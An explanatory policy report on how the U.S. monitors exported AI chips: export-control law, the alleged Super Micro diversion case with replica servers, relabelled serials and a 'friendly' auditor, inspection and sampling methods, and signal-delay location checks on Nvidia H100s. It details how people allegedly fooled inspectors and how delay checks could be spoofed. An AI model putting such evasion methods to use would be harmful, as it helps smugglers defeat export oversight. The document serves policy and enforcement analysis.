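# Monitoring U.S.-Designed AI Chips and Cloud Computing for National Security

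## What is monitored, for what purpose and under which powers

AI chips are processors that perform the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. U.S. companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones. Factories in Taiwan make them, and data centres around the world run them by the thousand, often for customers who rent them over the internet. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy these chips, mainly to keep them from China. Once a chip is abroad, the U.S. government has limited means of checking where it is, who is using it and what it is computing, and depends mostly on other people's records. Monitoring here means any method of getting this information, whether from shipping papers, inspections, signals from the chip itself or the customer records of cloud providers (companies that rent out computing).

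### The agency, the rules and the licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls on AI chips. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. BIS's rules under the act are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a list of controlled items called the Commerce Control List. Whether a seller needs permission to ship an item depends on why BIS controls it and where it is going.

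According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the statute covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, and it binds foreigners as well as Americans. The foreign direct product rule extends control to chips that foreign factories make with U.S. technology, so a processor that has never been in the United States can still need a U.S. licence.

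A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export. The application names the quantity and the end user, and BIS can attach conditions to its approval. BIS announces in advance how it will treat each kind of application. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all applications, while under "case-by-case review" the outcome is open. If a sale meets the fixed conditions of a licence exception, the seller doesn't need to apply. BIS is strictest with the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a U.S. arms embargo and include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that face their own licence requirements, wherever they are.

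The chip controls have changed almost every year. BIS issued the first on 7 October 2022, to stop China from acquiring chips and supercomputer parts that could help modernise its military. A year later, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes, it changed the test for which chips counted, replacing the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips with performance density, a measure of computing power relative to size. It also extended licensing to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through third countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide and capped how much computing power many countries could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026, in the same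 regulation that restricts remote access to chips (using a chip's computing power over a network without possessing the chip).

These rules measure chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has a TPP of about 16,000, based on a TechCrunch conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception in the Diffusion Rule that let any one recipient have up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s.

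In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on the H200, a close relative of the H100, moving it from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, provided that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips first. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December 2026 that Nvidia had told investors it no longer sold H200s under licence. The policy change still makes monitoring harder, because a recent controlled chip in Shanghai, which would be strong evidence of a violation under a flat ban, may now be there lawfully. An enforcement officer therefore has to know who owns the chip and what it is being used for.

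### From the designer to the renting customer

Nvidia designs the H100. A foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, fabricates the silicon, and a packaging firm turns it into a finished part. Foundries must already send BIS quarterly reports on certain designers they work for, but those reports cover who orders chips and are little help in finding Nvidia's finished products later.

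After that, chips reach customers by three routes described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and some buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. Others buy through a longer chain, in which a distributor sells to a reseller and the reseller sells to the data centre. The big distributors are TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. There are few distributors but very many resellers, most of them small firms around the world.

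Each sale is supposed to involve know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller or cloud provider establishes who its customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. In practice, exporters mostly collect documents listing the customer's name, address, incorporation date and declared affiliations, along with financial statements. Some also compare these with the local business registry.

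Export is the best-documented stage of a chip's journey. The exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment details electronically with the U.S. government and receives a transaction number as proof. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can consult the filing, but the public cannot. Other records include the commercial invoice, the bill of lading or air waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. An investigator can compare these records to check that the quantities and parties match.

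The filings add up to a total of past shipments, which does not show what is in the building today, and BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require chip owners to keep an inventory log. Inspectors therefore often lack a reliable list to check their chip counts against. Even a good list of serial numbers can be misleading, as the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro alleges.

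Chips first become seriously hard to track when they are resold. In Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald described the usual pattern: a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or some other third country imports the chips lawfully, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company vanishes. BIS can fine foreign resellers, and the Justice Department can indict people and seek their extradition. But Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later diversion (the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow) only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended it. BIS interprets knowledge fairly broadly. Sellers must ask questions when they see warning signs, or "red flags", and may not deliberately avoid finding out. Still, this standard gives them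 little reason to investigate beyond their own customers.

A chip can provide data only after a data centre has installed it, powered it and connected it to a network. It can then provide two kinds. Attestation is a statement about the chip's identity, firmware or configuration, cryptographically signed with a secret key inside the chip, which makes it much harder to fake than a sticker. Telemetry is machine data such as power draw, temperature and utilisation, which a monitoring program collects and sends on. By default, both stay with the operator or the software supplier.

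BIS loses sight of the chip a second time when the operator rents it out. Some operators are general cloud companies, and others are neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips. Both keep billing records and logs of which customer had which machines for how long, but BIS does not routinely receive them. The customer may also be serving someone else, for example by training a model for a parent company in another country, in which case even the operator's records may not name the company that the work is for.

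### Where the chip is, who has it and what it computes

Avellar and Grunewald sort monitoring methods by whether they show where a chip is, who acquires or rents it, or what it is used for, with a different concern behind each type.

Location matters because of smuggling. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China over three months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, which was hard to reconcile with reporting at the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since built a database of smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025. From these it estimates a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the computing power that China is estimated to have imported legally or made at home. The number is best taken as an order of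 magnitude, because it rests on allegations and on corrections for false, inflated and unreported cases, but the trade would be large even if the true figure were much lower.

Even if every chip stayed where it belonged, regulators would still need to know who has it, because restricted buyers can hide behind shell companies or rent chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced U.S. chips as controls on China tightened. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could lawfully rent time on them in a neighbouring country. Even a perfect location check would not flag such a chip. Some buyers make little effort to hide. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, lists direct acquisition by Chinese universities and research institutions among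 three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach users in China.

Use is the hardest of the three to establish, and it is closest to the reason for the controls, which is the fear that someone will use the chips for weapons design, military intelligence or the training of dangerous AI models. BIS's guidance of May 2025 treats it as a red flag when a data centre trains models for companies from arms-embargoed countries, since the work could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. U.S. persons who knowingly help with such training may need a licence. The buyer's identity is often a poor guide to use. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) includes a university that has supplied a ship-design institute belonging to a state-owned Chinese defence manufacturer. Such a university may use the same machines for teaching and for naval projects.

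One available clue is the amount of computing someone has done, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic on the kind of numbers AI models use. Speed is measured in FLOP per second. An H100 can perform roughly a thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so in a day it could do at most about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of such chips for weeks or months, which is hard to hide from whoever owns them. But Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers could miss them.

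Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections and signal-delay checks as highly effective for locating chips, KYC checks as moderately effective for identifying users, and comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as weak for verifying purpose. These ratings are their judgement and are not based on tests. The ordering is plausible, because location can be checked physically, while ownership has to be established from documents and a customer's purpose can change after the documents are signed.

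### How a government can bring monitoring about

BIS could not do most of this work with its own staff. The administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would not be enough. Most schemes therefore assign the work to chipmakers, exporters, cloud companies or outside auditors, and the government needs a way to get them to do it.

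Congress can require monitoring by statute. The Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported AI chips, was not yet law on 4 December 2026, though congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. A statute is slow to pass and hard to undo, and it can also settle what BIS may regulate, which is unsettled for cloud computing. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, and the bill that would have given it clear power over remote access never became law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

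BIS can also write a regulation, usually as an "interim final rule", which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. This is much faster, but a later administration can drop the rule just as quickly. Four months after publishing the Diffusion Rule, BIS said it would not enforce it.

A licence condition applies to one sale at a time. Examples include the laboratory test for H200s and the promises that applicants must make. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) mentions one such promise, a certification that the exports will not materially delay orders from U.S. customers. Only companies that want a licence have to accept such terms, but these can be demanding. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS could use them to limit what a foreign cloud company does with its chips after delivery.

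Reporting duties are less demanding, because a company may carry on its business as long as it reports it to the government, as foundries do every quarter. Other governments can impose such duties too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Governments can also offer inducements for information. BIS used to offer data centres Data Center Validated End User status, which let an approved operator receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if it kept inventory logs and reported twice a year. The November 2026 rule abolished that status, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), but kept a smaller arrangement of the same type. Sellers can ship without a licence to U.S.-headquartered companies in five countries with a high risk of diversion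 if the sellers send BIS monthly reports. A government can also pay informants, for instance with a share of any fine that results from their tip, because a warehouse clerk or a reseller's bookkeeper may know about a diversion that left no trace in any official record.

Last, officials can press companies to adopt monitoring voluntarily. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to explore location verification on advanced chips but did not order anyone to install it. Some companies have commercial reasons to cooperate. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that depends on U.S. chips, is developing a framework to make the use of its computing more transparent. Nvidia has had reason to hesitate, since customers abroad may distrust chips that can be used to monitor them. After questions from Chinese authorities, it publicly denied that its products contain "kill switches"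 or back doors. Smugglers will not take part in voluntary monitoring, but if most honest operators do, investigators will have fewer unexplained chips to look for.

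## Shipping records and site inspections: the Super Micro indictment

The oldest ways to check on an exported chip are to read its shipping records and to inspect it on site. Neither requires changing the chip, and BIS already inspects some buyers after delivery. A criminal case in New York gives an unusually detailed account of how a buyer might defeat both.

### The case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The main charge is conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The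 men are also charged with conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Super Micro is not a defendant. Its statement, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), calls the alleged conduct a breach of company policies and says the company is cooperating with the government.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, although nobody involved had a licence to do so.

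The department puts Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion. That figure covers everything Company-1 bought, though news reports often give it as the value of the diverted servers. The announcement's only figure specifically for diversion is at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. It gives no number of chips.

The announcement doesn't explain how investigators first learned of the scheme. Super Micro's own compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account based on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also said to have arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre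 space for the servers it was buying.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court when Constantin (2026) reported Sun's plea in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might turn up documents relevant to the defence. Sun's plea is strong evidence that some diversion took place, but the prosecutors' claims about Liaw and Chang are still allegations.

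### What a visual check proves

Prosecutors say the conspirators set up thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases, when the real servers were already in China. The replicas were first meant to deceive Super Micro's own auditors at a warehouse in August 2025. In December, the conspirators allegedly put new labels and serial-number stickers on some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, where Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer.

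According to the indictment, Sun sent photos and videos of the staged servers to a compliance auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*).

An inspector who reads labels in a warehouse can confirm that objects resembling the right servers, with the right numbers on them, were there during the visit. She can't tell whether a case contains a working chip, whether the number belongs to that chip, or whether any of it will be there next week. Boxed goods are the worst case because they aren't running, so she can test only the packaging.

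One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check everyone's credentials against a list submitted beforehand. They also recommend examining stickers for tampering and confirming that the equipment works. Since serial numbers can be forged, a stronger approach uses them only as a first screen and then requires attestation from a sample of powered-on chips. A replica would fail because it lacks the secret key needed to sign a reply. But inspectors would need electricity, time and some assurance that the reply came from the machine in front of them.

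An inspector can also check whether a customer's data centre could hold all the chips the customer has bought. Even without a list of serial numbers, the inspector may know roughly how many that is, and if the data centre couldn't hold them, something is probably wrong. This may be why the alleged scheme included false leases.

### Checks that need no change to the chip

Avellar and Grunewald describe several methods that BIS could put in place within about a year. The table gives their ratings, which are judgements rather than test results. The "accredited auditors" in the table would be private inspectors approved by BIS, but no such system exists yet.

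| Method | Who performs it | What it can detect | Rated effectiveness | Rated intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | BIS, accredited auditors or the exporter's compliance staff | Parties, quantities or destinations that don't match | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | BIS or accredited auditors | Missing, fake or relabelled equipment | High | Invasive |
| Remote inspection by fixed camera | BIS or accredited auditors | Missing equipment, or its later removal | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
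| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | BIS or accredited auditors | Equipment missing on the day of the call | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | BIS or accredited auditors pick the chips and the owner ships them | Chips that the owner can't produce at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |

Document tracing starts with a random sample of chips. The checker first compares the licence, or the claimed licence exception, with the purchase order, invoice, export filing and end-use statement. The checker then uses the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving records to see whether the goods moved as declared. Software could do much of this, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that companies upload their documents to a BIS platform where language models would review them. BIS already has the authority to do such reviews, though it is unclear how systematically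 it does them.

The low rating seems right. Tracing catches errors and careless fraud, but documents written by the same conspirators will usually be consistent. In the Super Micro case, the false documents allegedly named Company-1 as the end user from the start, so a checker who followed them would have ended up at Company-1's warehouse. Tracing also gets harder with each resale, because the records then belong to foreign companies that may refuse to share them. Its most realistic use is to confirm that U.S. companies and their subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers.

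Before an on-site inspection, the company sends its licence, inventory list, rack map and receiving logs. Inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with those records, take timestamped photographs and file a report with BIS. Visits may be scheduled or unannounced. The high rating fits an inspection in which someone opens and tests the machines, but it is too generous for a count of labelled boxes. Inspections are also expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald would keep them mainly for high-risk exports.

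Remote video is cheaper and can be done in two ways. One uses fixed cameras to cover the server room, each within view of another so that tampering is recorded. A certificate stored in each camera's hardware lets the auditor confirm which device the footage came from. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, similarly monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers. The other has an employee carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code the auditor has just made up. Unpredictable requests make it harder to play an old recording or a synthetic feed, though video generated in real time is a growing threat. They would also have made it harder to satisfy an auditor with the kind of pictures that Sun allegedly sent, because he chose what to film.

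Cameras and visits can show that declared chips are in a declared data centre, but they can't show chips in a building that nobody has told BIS about. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

Return requests shift the burden from inspectors to the chips' owner. BIS or an auditor picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips by an established courier to a nearby U.S. embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there compare each chip with the records and send it back. BIS could lend the owner replacement chips until then. An owner who misses the deadline can expect an investigation or an inspection.

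The 48-hour deadline is meant to show that the chip was in the country when the request arrived. It works well against someone who has resold the chips and can't get them back, but less well against a smuggler who still controls them, since 48 hours may be enough to fly one chip to Singapore or Kuala Lumpur. The scheme also needs a registry of who owns which chip, which BIS doesn't have. Covering chips re-exported from third countries would require the cooperation of foreign companies and governments. Embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to recognise a replica or a chip carrying another chip's number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

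### How many chips to check

Nobody can inspect every chip, but random sampling needs surprisingly few. Suppose that a share *p* of the chips on a list is missing and an inspector checks *n* of them at random. The probability that any one check finds its chip present is 1 − *p*, so the probability of finding at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the chips are missing and the inspector checks 300, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. With 100 checks, the chance falls to about 63 percent. If only one chip in a thousand is missing, the chance with 300 checks is about 26 percent.

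The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. In a small fleet, the odds are slightly better than the formula gives, because the inspector never checks the same chip twice.

The calculation assumes that the list is complete, that the inspector, not the owner, picks the sample, and that the owner can't move chips to meet the request. It also assumes that every check gives the right answer, which replicas are meant to prevent. If 1 percent of the chips are missing but a replica fools the inspector nine times out of ten, each check has only a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a missing chip, and the chance of finding at least one in 300 checks drops from 95 to 26 percent. If replicas fool the inspector every time, more checks won't help, even when all the real servers are gone. BIS would therefore gain more from testing a few dozen machines properly than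 from reading thousands of stickers.

When a sampled chip is missing, investigators have a reason to ask why, but they don't have proof of smuggling. The chip may be away for repair, or someone may have moved it without updating the inventory.

Return requests would be more disruptive when the sample is a large share of an operator's chips. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which found a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year, or nine in every 2,000. A sample of 300 would be trivial if spread over hundreds of thousands of chips. But if BIS wanted 95 percent confidence about one operator with 2,000 chips, of which 1 percent were missing, it would have to call in about 280 of them. Sending an inspector is probably easier for a single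 suspicious site.

### The scale of smuggling and the limits of BIS

The Super Micro case is the largest of several similar cases. In December 2025 prosecutors in Texas unsealed the guilty plea of Alan Hao Hsu, whose company smuggled or tried to smuggle $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China and Hong Kong. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that he bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and used false shipping papers to send them abroad. Prosecutors said such shipments were described as things like "adapter modules". They called his company a shell with virtually no assets, funded by more than $50 million in transfers traced to China. A serious check on who owned the customer might have stopped those sales before anyone wrote a shipping document. In October 2026 prosecutors charged a California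 man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), a press release from Sen. Mark Warner's office, cites reporting on at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million. Grunewald told Transformer that individual shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time, enough to go straight into a data centre. These cases make Epoch AI's smuggling estimate easier to believe, but they can't confirm it, since nobody knows what fraction of smugglers get caught.

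BIS is poorly equipped for a trade of this size. Avellar and Grunewald blame outdated technology and a small budget, and they expect the budget to fall short even if Congress grants the 2027 request. A single site visit can take a long time to arrange and may be inconclusive.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in 2024 over suspected diversion and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month. On 24 June, BIS officers carried out a post-shipment check at Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, and by mid-November 2026 the authorities had disclosed no charges against the company.

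BIS also depends on host governments whose aims may differ from its own. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed from the June visit, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. The ministry's *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore does prosecute fraud under its own law, and has done so in a separate case over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026) reports additional charges in that case against four people and new charges against four companies.

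Foreign investigators don't always get the information they seek from the United States. Singapore complained in November 2026 that the Justice Department and the FBI had given it little help on Super Micro, despite repeated requests since September 2025. It also accused the company of "limited cooperation", which Super Micro disputes, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. Taiwan has been more active, raiding six homes and three affiliated firms in June 2026 in a probe of illegal exports of Super Micro servers, as The Business Times' *Super Micro raided as Taiwan expands chip smuggling probe* (2026) reports.

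### Private auditors, hidden trackers and paid informants

Avellar and Grunewald support a proposal for BIS to accredit independent private auditors, which would add inspectors without adding many civil servants. The auditors could trace documents, visit data centres and direct video calls. They would submit serial numbers, discrepancies and photographs to a BIS database. BIS might also have to give them secure access to confidential export filings.

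An auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient to keep the exporter's business, and the Super Micro indictment describes insiders finding a "friendly" one. Accreditation would help if BIS could withdraw it, but BIS would first have to catch the bad audits. To do so, it could revisit a random sample of the sites that each auditor had approved, which would take far fewer officers than inspecting every site. It could also assign auditors itself instead of letting companies pick them. Without safeguards like these, accreditation might do little more than give official approval to weak inspections.

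Auditors mostly see chips before they leave or after they arrive. Reuters reported in August 2025 that U.S. authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were at high risk of diversion. A tracker can cover the journey, when the chips are switched off and can't be located by timing their replies to a server. But it reports the position of whatever it is attached to, which may be only the packaging. Anyone who repacks servers in unmarked boxes, as Company-1's shipper allegedly did, has a good opportunity to find the tracker or leave it behind. Trackers are therefore more useful for investigating a shipment already under suspicion than for routine monitoring.

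Paid informants are another possible source of information. If the indictment is accurate, somebody had to obtain thousands of replica servers, rent warehouse space for them and repack the real ones. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such people to come forward. BIS would have to set up a secure channel for reports, protect informants from retaliation and open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days. Someone whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The bill is modelled on the reward programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices U.S. financial markets.

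The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a companion bill the month before, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a statement from an advocacy group that supports the legislation. As of late May, the bill still needed a full House vote and the president's signature.

Because rewards come out of fines that BIS collects, the incentive would be strongest where the violator is a company with assets that U.S. authorities can reach. A clerk who exposes a shell company that has already vanished might get nothing. The bill also provides no new appropriation. Fines would pay for running the programme as well as for the rewards, so BIS could receive many tips, each credible one with a 60-day deadline, before it had collected much money.

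## Locating a chip by signal delay: the H100 prototype

Delay-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to reply to a check over a network, which sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. A chip that is running and connected can be checked many times a day, whereas an inspector sees it once, if at all, and an informant may never come forward. Computer scientists had already developed similar checks for cloud storage and region-restricted online content. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, proposed one for AI chips. The method has also run on Nvidia's H100, though published accounts of that prototype contain few details.

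### How a reply limits distance

The check needs a landmark server (a trusted server at a known location) and a chip with its own secret key.

1. The landmark server picks a new random number and sends it to the chip. This number is the challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip and not from another machine.
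4. The server notes how long the exchange took, from sending the challenge to receiving the reply. This is the round-trip time.

The number has to be new each time because otherwise an old reply would pass as a fresh one. The server then calculates how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. The limit holds even if the two routes differ, since neither can be shorter than the straight line between the server and the chip.

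Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away if the signal went through fibre, and at most 1,500 km away through any medium. A round trip to Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre and about 17 milliseconds even in a vacuum, so a 10-millisecond reply means the chip is not there.

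Real replies always take longer than the minimum because cables bend around coasts and cities, routers hold data briefly, and signing takes time. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre limit. Kuala Lumpur is about 310 km from Singapore, so a chip there could in theory reply in 3.1 milliseconds. If the cables, routers and signing bring the total to 6 milliseconds, the reply shows only that the chip is within 600 km. The server could subtract the usual signing time, but then a chip that signed faster than usual might be farther away than the calculated limit.

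A second landmark narrows the area. Penang is about 600 km from Singapore, and Kuala Lumpur is roughly halfway between them. If a landmark in Penang also gets a reply in 6 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 km of both cities. The overlap between the two circles is about 39 percent of the area of either one.

A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. At 200 milliseconds the fibre limit is 20,000 km, half the Earth's circumference, so the chip could be anywhere. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on checking rented chips, notes that whoever runs the machine can always add delay. A slow reply therefore can't show that a chip has left the country.

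Checking for smuggling requires confirming that a chip isn't in a restricted country, which can be done without finding its exact position. IAPS considers this a narrower problem than finding a chip that could be anywhere, which it says is unsolved in several respects. If a chip was sold to Malaysia, for example, its owner has already declared where it is, and one fast reply to a landmark near that location is enough to confirm that the chip isn't in China.

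### Placing and calibrating the landmarks

The speed of light sets a safe but loose limit on how far a chip can be from a landmark. An unsigned implementation outline, which builds on Brass and Aarne's report and is also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes a tighter limit. The landmarks first time signals to one another. These delays and the known distances between landmarks give a curve showing the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95 percent of the measurements falling below it. Several landmarks near the chip's declared location then each time about 20 exchanges with the chip and keep the fastest, because congestion can only slow a signal down. Their combined results give a probable region for the chip.

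The tighter limit is less certain. If about 5 percent of ordinary measurements fall outside the curve, an honest owner's chip will sometimes appear to be in the wrong place. The outline therefore recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when suspicious readings persist.

Local routing can also distort distance estimates. Some internet providers send domestic traffic through another country and back, which makes two machines in the same city appear far apart. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists converting delay into distance as a separate technical problem and suggests using data about network infrastructure as a second check.

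Landmarks are most useful near data centres that import many chips and near the borders of restricted countries, though location is harder to verify near borders. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a landmark on the Taiwanese side could rule out the Chinese mainland there only if a reply arrived in under about 1.3 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time for routing or signing. Denser landmarks would help a little. The unsigned outline also suggests adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals at such sites, but the owner would have to install antennas.

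### The prototype and later tests

The H100 suited the prototype because it can already prove its identity cryptographically. Nvidia built that feature for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the operator of the machine processing it. The prototype used this feature in its replies to landmark servers. According to Transformer, those servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines. The prototype therefore needed no new chip hardware or purpose-built network.

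It is hard to judge how well the prototype worked. Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary". Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary in favour of mandatory location checks, mentions the demonstration and claims country-level precision for the method. *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, refers to working H100 prototypes and claims a precision of about 50 miles (80 km) for the method in general. None of these accounts, nor Transformer's, names the people who built the prototype or gives its measured error, and none describes a trial on a large fleet or against an owner who was trying to cheat. The prototype is good evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but BIS can't use it to estimate how often the check would be wrong.

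Cloud Run is also a convenient landmark rather than an ideal one. The unsigned outline advises against using data centres as landmarks if they route traffic through private long-distance networks, because these can add misleading delays. The largest cloud companies have such networks.

Most of the accuracy figures come from ordinary computers on the internet. The outline cites a 2022 study by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz that located machines in Europe with a median error of under 100 km, using 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500. Another study reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. Half the estimates are worse than the median. An error of 100 km would not matter for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, but it would be serious in Seoul, which is less than 100 km from North Korea.

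*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports one newer test, which used signal delays to locate rented AI chips. The estimates were more precise when landmarks were closer. The uncertainty was 79 km for a B200, a more recent Nvidia chip than the H100, in an area with many landmarks, and 298 km for an older Nvidia V100 whose nearest reliable landmark was farther away.

That test identified the chip by a hardware fingerprint, a pattern of physical characteristics that distinguishes one chip from another, whereas the H100 prototype used the chip's secret key. The fingerprint method works on rented chips that don't let customers reach the attestation feature, but its guarantee is weaker, and someone must have recorded the fingerprint beforehand. The timing part works the same way in both, so the result supports the claim that internet delays are regular enough to locate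 a chip to within about 80 km in a well-covered area, although two chip models are a small sample.

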